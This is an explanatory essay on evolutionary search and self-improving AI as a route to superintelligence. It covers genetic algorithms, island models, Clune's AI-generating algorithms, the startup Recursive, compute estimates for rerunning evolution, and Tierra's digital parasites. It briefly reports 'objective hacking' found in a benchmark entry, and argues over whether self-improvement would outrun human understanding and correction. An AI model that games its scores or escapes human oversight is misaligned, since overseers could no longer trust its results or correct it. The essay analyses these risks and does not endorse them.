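# Evolutionary search across connected populations of AI systems as a route to superintelligence

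## The proposal and how evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search solves problems by trial and selection. A computer scores a set of candidate solutions, discards the worst, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats the process. This requires a way to recognise better solutions, but nobody has to know how to construct one. Some researchers want to apply the method to AI systems themselves by copying them, varying the copies, keeping those that do best, and letting many connected systems share their improvements. The argument is that this process, if pursued far enough, could produce superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought, and could do so faster than people can follow.

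Few of the people who work on this would accept the whole proposal. It has five premises, and each could be false even if the others are true.

1. Selection among variants can raise general intelligence, and not just skill at one task.
2. Connected systems supply more variation than an isolated one, and they spread gains to each other.
3. A digital generation is short. A computer can copy and test a program in far less time than an animal takes to grow up and breed.
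4. Better systems make better variants, so gains compound.
5. The result outruns human understanding and correction.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth claim. If only the first three hold, evolution is a quick and useful way to improve software, but the improvement may well level off. The fifth doesn't follow from the other four, since people could in principle keep choosing what counts as success however fast the process ran.

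Researchers call the fourth premise recursive self-improvement, meaning improvement that also raises a system's ability to make further improvements. They disagree about how much of it has to be automatic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies count any feedback from AI into the next model, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous loop. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, which meets the looser definition. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was worried about the fully autonomous kind because AI works much faster than people do, so research speeds up as AI does more of it.

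### A genetic algorithm, step by step

The genetic algorithm is the oldest form of the method and the simplest to explain. It stores each candidate as a string of symbols, analogous to a genome, and the strings together form the population. An evaluator, which is a test or a program, gives each string a numerical score called its fitness. New strings arise by mutation, which changes one parent, or by recombination, which joins parts of two or more parents. Offspring keep most of what their parents had. Without this heredity, a good score in one round would have no effect on the next. One round of variation, evaluation and selection is called a generation.

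In a simple example, each candidate is a string of five bits, and its fitness is the number of ones. The starting population is 01101, 11000, 01000 and 10011, with fitness 3, 2, 1 and 3, a mean of 2.25. Cutting the first and last strings after the first bit and swapping their tails joins 0 to 0011, giving 00011, and 1 to 1101, giving 11101. There are now six strings for four places in the population.

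| String | Origin | Fitness | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11101 | recombination | 4 | yes |
| 01101 | starting population | 3 | yes |
| 10011 | starting population | 3 | yes |
| 11000 | starting population | 2 | yes (wins a tie) |
| 00011 | recombination | 2 | no |
| 01000 | starting population | 1 | no |

The mean of the survivors is 3.0. Then mutation flips the fourth bit of 11101 and produces 11111, the best string there is.

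That flip was lucky. Of the five single-bit changes open to 11101, four turn a one into a zero and make it worse, and the algorithm has no way of telling in advance which is which. Recombination could also have got there, because cutting 11101 and 10011 after the third bit and swapping the tails gives 11111 and 10001. (Working genetic algorithms usually leave more to chance than this one, and give fitter strings better odds of breeding instead of simply ranking them.)

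There are only 32 strings of five bits, so one could try them all, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, far too many to try. Even so, a crude search can find the string of all ones quickly. It starts from all zeros, flips one random bit at a time and keeps only the flips that turn a zero into a one. When k zeros remain, a random flip hits one of them with probability k/100, so the average wait is 100/k flips. The waits add up to 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 519 flips on average.

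The search needs fewer tries than guessing only because the fitness score gives credit for each correct bit. If the evaluator instead gave 1 to the all-ones string and 0 to every other string, a string with 99 ones would score no better than a string with none. Selection could not favor strings with more ones, so the search would amount to guessing.

The first serious difficulty for premise 1 is that scores can fail to guide the search. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) borrows an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, and so would its descendants for a very long time, so the scores would give no basis for selection. Worse, a score can reward steps that lead to a dead end. In Clune's example, rewarding engineers for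 heating food faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came from work on radar. One common remedy is to keep an archive of past variants, including weaker ones, so that a variant with a poor score can still become a parent later.

Genetic algorithms in the narrow sense evolve strings like these and rely heavily on recombination. Genetic programming evolves whole programs, typically by swapping or rewriting branches of their code. Evolution strategies add random noise to lists of real numbers and move towards the versions that score well.

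### Islands, the simplest connected population

A single population tends to fill up with the descendants of one early winner. Recombination then produces little that is new, because the parents are nearly identical. The standard solution is the island model, which splits the population into several islands, lets each evolve alone for a number of generations, then copies the best members of each island to a neighbour, where they replace the worst. The cycle then repeats.

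The five-bit example shows how copying strings between islands helps. Suppose every string on one island now ends in 00, and the best is 11100. Crossing strings within that island can't produce 11111, because no string there has a 1 in either of the last two places. On another island, every string starts with 00, and the best is 00111, so crossing can't produce 11111 there either. But if 00111 is copied to the first island, it can be crossed with 11100. Cutting both strings after the third bit and swapping their tails produces 11111 as one of the offspring.

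So premise 2 has a real mechanism behind it, but the mechanism depends on the islands having been apart long enough to become different. If migrants cross after every generation, the islands behave as one large population, and whichever variant leads early spreads everywhere and displaces the alternatives. If migrants never cross, the two halves of the answer are never combined. A useful rate of exchange lies between these extremes and varies with the problem. A network of AI systems that instantly shares every gain with all its members might therefore do worse than a slower network, at least on problems where the early leader is on the wrong track. It also matters whether the members differ in the first place, because a thousand systems built on the same underlying model could behave much like a single island.

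### What there is to evolve in an AI system

Most of today's AI did not come out of evolutionary search. Its core is the neural network, in effect a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and the usual way to set the weights is gradient descent. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, that is, whether raising the weight a little would make the error larger or smaller, and by how much. Every weight takes a small step downhill:

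new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

With a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6. A step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6, and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step moves w to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69. Training a large network means doing this for all the weights at once, over and over.

Mutation provides no such direction. The only way to find out whether a change helps is to make it and run the test, so gradient descent usually takes much less computation where a slope exists. But evolution needs only a score, so it can also work on things that have no slope, such as program code or the wording of an instruction.

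A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in very large amounts of text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, answer questions and write programs. The model outputs only text, so engineers make it act by running it in a loop. Ordinary software reads the output, carries out any command it contains, such as running a program or searching the web, and feeds the result back in as new text. This repeats until the task is done. A language model run this way with tools is called an agent, and the code, prompts and tools around the model are its scaffold. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another.

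An evolutionary process can therefore vary an AI system's weights, the scaffold around fixed weights, or a separate program that the agent is working on. Heredity is easy to implement in every case, because copying an AI system means copying files.

Language models have also changed where mutations come from. A model trained on a great deal of code can propose an edit for a reason, whereas a classical algorithm flips a bit at random. When Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a project in which an agent runs experiments on the training of a small model, some critics replied that this kind of automated search already existed. The older systems tended to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to choose what to try, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy called one branch of that work, the automated search for neural network designs, "totally useless by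 comparison" with a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. He was defending his own project, and he overstated his case. Seven years earlier, Clune had cited automatically discovered designs that held the record on two standard image-recognition benchmarks, both of which many researchers had worked on. But an agent can search more widely than the older methods because it can rewrite anything in the program, not just the network's design.

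### From Turing's child machine to Recursive

Alan Turing set out most of the analogy in 1950 in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which suggested building a "child machine" and educating it instead of programming an adult mind. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process with evolution. The structure of the child machine stood for the hereditary material, changes to it for mutations, and the experimenter's judgement for natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, partly because the experimenter need not wait for random mutations. Someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Turing's proposal contains premise 1 and a version of premise 3. Language models now do much what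 he described the experimenter doing when they propose edits.

In Turing's scheme, however, a human makes the improvements, and the child machine has no part in designing its successor. Three years earlier, in a 1947 lecture recalled in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Turing had described a machine that alters its own instructions as a mechanism for learning, and added that this "does not get us very far". In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber dates the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement to his own 1987 diploma thesis, a claim that calls for some caution because he is assessing his own work.

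Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, gave the fullest modern statement of the proposal. He contrasted two routes to general AI. On the "manual" route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. On the other, they build an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns as much of this as possible by itself. It needs three parts, which he called pillars: a search for network designs, a search for learning rules, and the automatic generation of the tasks on which the learners train. He thought the third was the hardest and least studied, and also unavoidable, because a fixed world limits what can evolve in it. For example, systems that play Go against themselves get extremely good at Go, but no amount of such play will teach them to drive or write poetry.

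Clune gave two main reasons to expect success. The first is that learned components have repeatedly outperformed hand-designed ones in machine learning once there was enough data and computing power. The second is that the approach has already worked once. Darwinian evolution, which he called a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", started from simple replicators and produced the human mind. He conceded that this took unfathomable amounts of computation, but he bet that researchers could extract what made it work and run that with much less. The scheme has two loops. The outer loop is slow and wasteful, as evolution was, but it only has to run once. It produces a learner that picks up new things quickly in the inner loop, as people do.

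Clune insisted that his proposal is not an "evolutionary approach", for two reasons. First, the outer loop could use evolution or gradient-based methods. Second, many in machine learning had dismissed evolutionary methods, and he did not want his idea dismissed along with them. The first reason is a good one, and it limits what can be claimed for evolution in particular. If Clune's route does lead to a self-improving system, selection among variants may have contributed a lot or very little.

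On premise 5 he was blunter than most of the critics. He said the approach is "by definition" an attempt to set off a runaway process that ends in intelligence greater than ours. It would probably produce a machine whose inner workings nobody understands, and whose values are less likely to match human ones than those of a machine built piece by piece. He thought a sudden jump was unlikely any time soon and expected signs of progress first, but he did not rule it out.

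Clune has since co-founded a company to do it. Recursive Superintelligence, or Recursive, came out of secrecy in May 2026 with more than $650 million in funding, a valuation of $4.65 billion and fewer than 30 staff, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs it. On its home page, the company presents Darwinian and cultural evolution as the model to follow, describing them as processes that build up an archive of discoveries and "have no ceiling". It says the "fastest path to superintelligence" is AI that recursively improves itself using open-ended algorithms, meaning algorithms that can keep producing new and more complex results. Another co-founder, Tim Rocktäschel, offers a version of premise 5 in which knowledge passes an "information barrier" and then grows too fast for humans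 to take in. He sees this barrier as a reason to automate science. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* traces the idea of the barrier to the novelist Stanisław Lem.

At its launch the company had published no technical results. The first came on June 11, in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Its system proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment, checks the result and chooses the next one. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones, which resembles recombination between islands, though Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, found the founders guarded about how exactly they work. The company reported records on three benchmarks:

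- In five minutes of training on one graphics chip, a small language model reached an error of 0.9109 bits per byte of text, against a previous best of 0.9372.
- In a race to train a small model to a set standard, the time fell from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- On 235 low-level programs for graphics chips, the mean score rose from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated optimum.

The first result bears on premise 2. The previous best came from autoresearch@home, a public effort in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents build on Karpathy's set-up together. That is a connected population in the full sense, and a single company's system beat it. Before comparing the two, Recursive also had to remove some minor objective hacking from the community's best entry, meaning tricks that raised the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. This suggests that adding more participants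 is not enough, but it doesn't refute premise 2. The company's system is itself made up of many connected lines of search, and comparing final scores doesn't separate the effect of connection from that of computing power or better engineering.

In July the company signed a $410 million computing deal with Amazon's cloud division. In Amazon's press release (2026), Socher said that the system could already outperform years of human optimisation and that this "advantage will compound". The first claim is true of the training race in the sense that the system beat a record reached after two years of human effort, by 2.2 seconds, or just under 3%. The second claim is premise 4, stated as a forecast.

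In October, Recursive released Flint, a free coding model small enough to run on a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* credits the research system, by now called the Eureka Machine, with contributing to nearly every part of the model. The system's search over designs started from a network of 35 billion weights, with 3 billion active for each token. It settled on 40 billion with 2.5 billion active, which had the best projected mix of speed and coding skill among the configurations it tested. The system also compressed a part of the model that engineers normally leave alone, and wrote custom code for Apple and Nvidia chips. Nvidia, which is also an investor, says this code made Flint 55% faster on its machines, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*. Recursive measured the coding scores itself. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude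 Code gratis e senza cloud*, an update, Flint 1.1, raised the share of tasks completed in one widely used scaffold from 67% to 93.5%, again by Recursive's count, mainly through retraining on how to format commands to tools.

Flint is decent evidence that automated variation and selection can do a good deal of the engineering in a modern language model, but it is not yet evidence of compounding. Compounding would require a Eureka Machine that does better research because of the models it has produced, and Recursive lists such a process among its aims. Flint seems unlikely to drive that process, since the company itself advises that the model may need more guidance than larger closed models. Socher's own standard is stricter still. According to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, he considers one AI improving another to be merely improvement, and holds that recursive self-improvement requires ideas,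 implementation and validation all to run without people. Flint falls short of this standard because a team of people and agents built it. Socher also rejects premise 5. He told reporters that fears of losing control belong to science fiction and that people able to interrupt the process will always supervise it, according to Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026). His co-founder Clune seems more worried. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes of sleepless nights over the dangers, but he continues because he expects the benefits to be larger and believes somebody will build the technology anyway.

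In July 2026, Clune told Schlak that he put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on the subject at Stanford, was more doubtful in the same article. He said that people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results, so an open-ended process could stall after its first loop. Recursive picked its three benchmarks partly because they have clear metrics and tests that it could harden against cheating, but no such test exists for general intelligence.

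## Biological evolution: what it proves and what repeating it would cost

Others drew encouragement from the evolution of the human mind before Clune did. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, without miracles. If evolution can do that, he reasoned, people can probably build human-level AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been making similar arguments since the 1970s. He compared human-level AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

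Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, though, so the comparison with flight leaves open how engineers would create intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore split the argument in two. The "argument from problem difficulty" is that if a blind search found a design for intelligence, such designs can't be very rare, so engineers will find one too, by whatever method. The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the search itself. The argument from problem difficulty isn't enough to support a plan to breed a superintelligence, because it would hold even if engineers created intelligence by gradient descent.

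The example also stops at the human level. Nothing in the history of life shows how much further selection would have gone.

### Was intelligence hard to evolve?

Both arguments assume that intelligence was, in Shulman and Bostrom's term, "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that most planets with life would eventually produce it. The fact that it evolved here is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligence, everyone who wondered about the odds would live on a planet where it had.

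Philosophers disagree about how much this observation-selection effect weakens the evidence from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom consider two principles for reasoning about one's own existence. Under one of them, the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from all observers of some relevant kind. Our own existence then doesn't help us decide whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because in either case all evolved observers find that evolution succeeded on their planet.

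The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers like you. If intelligence is easy to evolve, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets have such observers as if it is hard, so the assumption multiplies the odds of the easy theory by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all the biological evidence favored the hard theory by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the assumption should still be almost certain that the easy theory is true. A principle that settles a biological question before anyone examines the biological evidence is hard to trust, so the rest of the case relies on evidence that still counts under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone.

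The best such evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability independently. The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened once, among our own ancestors, but not that any step happened twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split off about 100 million years ago and seem comparable to the great apes in intelligence. Humans could have evolved without any of these animals, so their abilities count against the idea that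 getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal took extraordinary luck.

These lineages are weaker evidence if their brains work in a way that can't be extended. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but nobody can turn one into a general intelligence by adding to it. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that all of these lineages inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons might have been the hard part. A shared inheritance like this can be easy to miss. Eyes evolved many times in very different forms, but all of them use the same family of proteins, which the common ancestor already had. Only the human lineage went from crow-level to human-level intelligence, though that may only be because the first species to get there takes over the niche, as humans did when every other hominid died out.

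The timing of human evolution also gives a clue to how improbable it was, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson worked out. Suppose that the route to intelligence includes several "hard steps", each with an average wait longer than the whole habitable life of the planet. The chance of completing n such steps in a time t grows as tⁿ, so planets that succeed tend to do so near the end of the time available. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that would finish as early as ours did is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or a little over a fifth. With 20 steps it is about 1%, and with 100 it is less than one in a billion. Our evolution may therefore have included a few hard steps, but probably not hundreds. In the same model, at most one of them is likely to have happened in the 6 million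 years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

This supports premise 1 fairly well for the part of evolution that matters most to AI, from simple nervous systems to clever brains. It supports the premise much less for earlier steps, such as the origin of neurons. Engineers can skip those steps if artificial neurons capture whatever made biological ones useful.

### The price of a rerun

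Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing it would take to run evolution again. They counted neurons because evaluation usually takes the most computing in an evolutionary search, and evaluating an animal means letting its brain develop and work. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second, a realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million, and the most detailed models need thousands of times more.

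Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would require a computer that performs between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (The listed inputs seem to give a lower bound of 10³⁴, not 10³¹, but the other uncertainties are much larger.) The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were then improving tenfold every 6.7 years, and at that rate supercomputers would have needed about another century to reach the bottom of the range.

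The best-known later figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 draft report forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI, a research institute, explains in its summary, the framework treats computing power as a key bottleneck. Cotra took six biological quantities as guesses at how much of it training would need. The largest is the evolution anchor, the total computation performed by all the nervous systems in the history of life. Her inputs, which Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out, are simple enough to multiply by hand:

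10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ operations per second each = 10⁴¹ operations

The number of seconds is rounded from the billion years since the first neurons. The typical animal in the calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. The best-studied species has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's animals would have about 3 × 10²³ in total. That agrees with the estimate in *How many neurons are there?* (2018) of between 10²³ and 10²⁴ on Earth today, which is well below Shulman and Bostrom's deliberately high figure.

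The estimate depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that the computation evolution used to produce intelligence was the activity of neurons. The other is that human designers and their algorithms are at least as efficient as natural selection, which makes 10⁴¹ a soft upper bound rather than a best guess. Cotra gave the anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

For comparison, the largest training run with a published estimate had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch in September 2025. Companies have probably run larger ones since. The gap is a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴, which would take about 20 years to close if the largest runs grew fivefold each year. But much of the recent growth came from buying more chips, and budgets can't keep growing that fast for two decades. At the rate of hardware improvement that Shulman and Bostrom used, closing the gap would take 96 years.

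One can also estimate evolution's computation from sunlight, without counting neurons. Ege Erdil, another critic of the anchor, divided the total energy that Earth has received from the Sun by the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit, and got 10⁴⁵ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt, in a two-month part-time project, replaced the physical limit with the rate at which a human body turns energy into computation and got about 2 × 10⁴⁰, or 6 × 10⁴⁰ using the rate for the brain alone. Both figures still err on the high side, because most sunlight never reaches anything that computes.

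| Basis of the estimate | Operations | Years to reach at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end, one-year run | 3 × 10³⁸ | 17 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, sunlight at the body's efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 19 |
| Cotra, neurons | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| Erdil, sunlight at the physical limit | 10⁴⁵ | 26 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end, one-year run | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 35 |

The estimates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of ten trillion in computation but by only 18 years in time, so whether growth continues matters more than which estimate is right.

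There are good reasons to think a competent engineer would need far less than any of these. Evolution was not directed at intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, so selection often works against bigger ones, and much of it acted on other traits, such as those that help immune systems and parasites defeat each other. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always killed their carriers. An engineer could set a smooth series of harder and harder intelligence tests, and could often score a candidate without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom thought such advantages might reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to choose between these figures. A reduction of five orders would cut the 20 years to about 13, and a reduction of ten would cut them to six. If the reduction is 25 orders, training runs passed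 the requirement long ago.

Most of the reasons for a higher figure concern the animals' environment. Natural evolution took place in an environment that already existed, whereas a programmer has to simulate one. Jennifer Lin, one of the critics Ahuja and Schmidt review, thinks this could take up a significant fraction of the total computation, though she gives no number. A blogger estimated that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10⁶⁰ operations. That seems excessive, since there is no obvious reason why the best environment for evolving abstract reasoning should resemble the Cambrian sea. Testing robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but Shulman and Bostrom think that repeating the important developments that way might take millions of years, which would defeat premise 3.

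Repeating evolution could also take more compute if intelligence arose on Earth by luck. If intelligence was hard to evolve, one rerun of Earth's history would probably fail, and the estimate would have to include many reruns. The largest numerical correction for luck among the criticisms that Ahuja and Schmidt collected multiplies Cotra's figure by up to a million.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of Cotra's wider forecast, credits it with foreseeing the present AI boom but finds that its central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, no longer looks plausible because most current estimates are earlier. Today's models learned by gradient descent from human-written text, so their success doesn't show that repeating evolution would take little compute. The evolution anchor still matters as a warning about brute force, since a search as wasteful as nature's would need more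 compute than will be available for a long time.

### How much a generation can learn

Computing power is one measure of what evolution requires, and the number of generations is another. Each round of selection can add only a limited amount of information to a population, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

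If a breeder keeps one of k variants, it takes log₂(k) bits to specify which one, so eight variants give 3 bits. The choice passes on no more information than this to the next generation, however long the variants were tested and whatever the test measured. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post, applies this rule to two parents who have 16 children, of whom two survive. One in eight survives, so natural selection can supply at most 3 bits.

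The post traces this reasoning to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. In his measure, a type that starts at a frequency p and takes over the population adds log₂(1/p) bits of genetic information. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that the formula can overcount. If only two types are possible, learning which of them won gives at most one bit, but the formula gives about 10 bits for a type that started at one in 1,000. It is safest to treat such figures as upper limits. Actual selection usually falls well short of them because many animals die from bad luck rather than bad genes. Noisy tests similarly reduce the information gained by selecting among programs.

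Selection adds information slowly even at its maximum rate. The 1.5% or so of the human genome that codes for proteins holds roughly 10⁸ bits, at two bits per letter. A breeder who keeps one variant in 100 gains at most 6.6 bits per generation, so accumulating 10⁸ bits would take at least about 15 million generations. That is 174 days at one second per generation, or about 1,700 years at one hour. Premise 3 therefore depends on how long it takes to test a variant as well as how quickly a computer can copy one.

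With a larger population, selection could keep one variant in a million instead of one in 100. That would take 10,000 times as many tests but only triple the gain per generation, from 6.6 bits to 19.9. At an hour per generation, the wait would still be about 570 years. On these figures, adding more systems to a network would be a poor way to speed up evolution.

The physicist David MacKay showed in 1999 that recombination can let a population gain information faster. His model is a bigger version of the five-bit example. A genome has G genes, each with a good and a bad setting, and fitness is the number of good settings. In each generation the population produces twice as many offspring as it has room for and keeps the better half. The population gains up to about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variety, but it can gain on the order of √G bits if parents also recombine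 their genes.

The square root comes from the spread of the scores. Suppose half the settings are good at the start. The offspring's scores then vary around G/2 like the number of heads in G coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genes, which restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can gain about as much again. With G at 10⁸, the standard deviation is 5,000 and one generation gains about 4,000 good settings. The whole search takes on the order of 10,000 generations, which is under three hours at one second per generation and about 14 months at one hour per generation.

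This doesn't break the limit on what selection can pass on, because that limit, one bit when half the offspring are kept, applies to a single line of descent. When a population of N produces 2N offspring and loses half of them, the survival or death of each one can provide up to about one bit, or about 2N bits in total. Recombination lets one descendant inherit from many of the survivors, whereas without it one lineage eventually takes over and whatever selection had found in the others is lost. Collecting 10⁸ bits in 10,000 generations requires an average of 10,000 bits per generation, so the population needs at least thousands of members.

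An addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the result some independent support. The post had also derived a limit on how much genetic information selection can maintain against harmful mutations, but a simulation with recombination failed to match it. Wei Dai rewrote the program and reported that the amount selection can maintain is proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate. MacKay's model gives the same relationship. If each of G genes goes wrong with probability m per generation, mutation spoils about mG genes per generation while selection repairs about √G, and the two balance when G is about 1/m². For a mutation rate of one in 100 million, that is 10¹⁶ genes. If selection could repair only one gene per generation, the two would balance at 1/m, or 10⁸ genes.

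The weak point is the assumption that fitness is additive, meaning that each gene contributes the same amount regardless of the others. Real genes interact heavily, and lines of code interact even more. Half of one sorting program joined to half of another usually won't sort. When the value of one part depends on many others, shuffling destroys good combinations about as readily as it makes them, and the √G gain shrinks or disappears. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for systems whose parts work independently, and weak for those in which every part depends on the others.

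All of these limits assume that variation is blind. They restrict how much information selection can add, but not how much is already in the source of the variants. Suppose that a program has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible edits and only one of them fixes a fault. A blind mutation operator needs about a million tries on average, and selection has to supply all 20 bits. An operator that draws on knowledge of programming might give the right edit a one-in-four chance. It would then need four tries on average, and selection would supply only 2 bits because the operator already had the other 18. Language models can serve as such operators, and they can also use error messages, which may contain far more information than the fact that a variant failed.

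A language model gets most of those 18 bits from what people have already written. On a problem where that writing offers no hint, the model's odds of proposing the right edit fall back towards one in a million. If its training steers it away from the right edit, the odds can fall even lower, and a blind search would do better.

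## Tierra and its descendants: self-copying programs on one computer and on a network

Since about 1990, researchers have watched evolution in small worlds of self-copying programs, which, unlike the history of life, can be rerun with little compute. In a genetic algorithm, the surrounding software scores the candidates and copies the best ones. Each program in these worlds instead contains the code for copying itself, so its fitness is its success at being copied, and nobody has to write a scoring function.

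Thomas Ray, an ecologist then at the University of Delaware, built the best-known system of self-copying programs and named it Tierra, Spanish for Earth. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that selection by preset criteria "can never be as creative as natural selection", because freely evolving creatures would find ways of exploiting each other that no designer would think of. He hoped for a digital counterpart to the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared within a geologically short time. He wrote the first organism by hand and did not try to recreate the origin of life.

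### How Tierra works

Ray's first organism, the ancestor, was a program of 80 machine instructions that only copied itself. It ran in a block of memory he called the soup, which had room for 60,000 instructions, or 750 ancestors. Each program had its own virtual processor, and Tierra ran the programs in turn, each for a small slice of time. The ancestor located its own beginning and end, reserved a free block of the same size, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy, which then got its own processor. When the soup filled up, Tierra removed the oldest programs and those that had made the most errors. Occasional copying mistakes were the mutations.

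Ordinary machine code is poorly suited to evolution because almost any random change breaks it. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) reports that mutations in an earlier system, Steen Rasmussen's Coreworld, produced so many unstable organisms that scientific experiments were impossible. Ray designed a less fragile language with only 32 instructions, about the size of the genetic code. He also changed how a program jumps from one part of its code to another. Normally a jump gives the exact address of its target, so a single wrong digit sends it to the wrong place. In Tierra, a jump gives a short pattern, such as 0001, and the processor goes to the nearest stretch of code with the complementary pattern, 1110. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind to molecules whose shapes fit theirs.

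The nearest match may be in a neighbouring program. A Tierran program can write only to its own memory, but it can run other programs' code, and this ability led to most of what happened next.

### Parasites and their enemies

Tierra produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand stories from researchers in the field. Ray had expected to spend years tinkering before anything interesting appeared.

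The simplest change was that programs became shorter. A shorter program has less to copy, so it leaves more offspring. The smallest replicator to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware Messenger. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of about 3.6, so the rest of the gain must have come from more efficient copying.

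Other programs became short by dropping the copying code. When one of these parasites is due to copy itself, its jump finds the matching pattern in a neighbour, and it runs the neighbour's copying code on its own processor. The neighbour loses nothing directly, but it now has a competitor that reproduces faster. Parasites can't reproduce without hosts nearby, so their numbers depend on the number of hosts.

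Some hosts then evolved immunity. To make a copy, a processor has to keep a record of its program's location and length. An immune host's copying code doesn't preserve this record, so a parasite that runs the code loses its own record. The host also has to measure itself again before each copy, which takes extra time, according to an account in the archive of Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology. In some runs, parasites overcame the defence by measuring themselves again too.

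Hyper-parasites captured the parasites' processors. Ray's *hyper-parasites* (1995) analyzes one that differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying code, that code jumps to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. There, the parasite's processor measures the hyper-parasite and writes the result over the parasite's record of its own size and location. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

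After hyper-parasites had driven out the parasites, the soup filled with closely related programs. Some evolved so that they could reproduce only in groups, by passing control of their processors between neighbours. Cheaters then evolved that sat between the cooperating programs and seized control as it was passed along.

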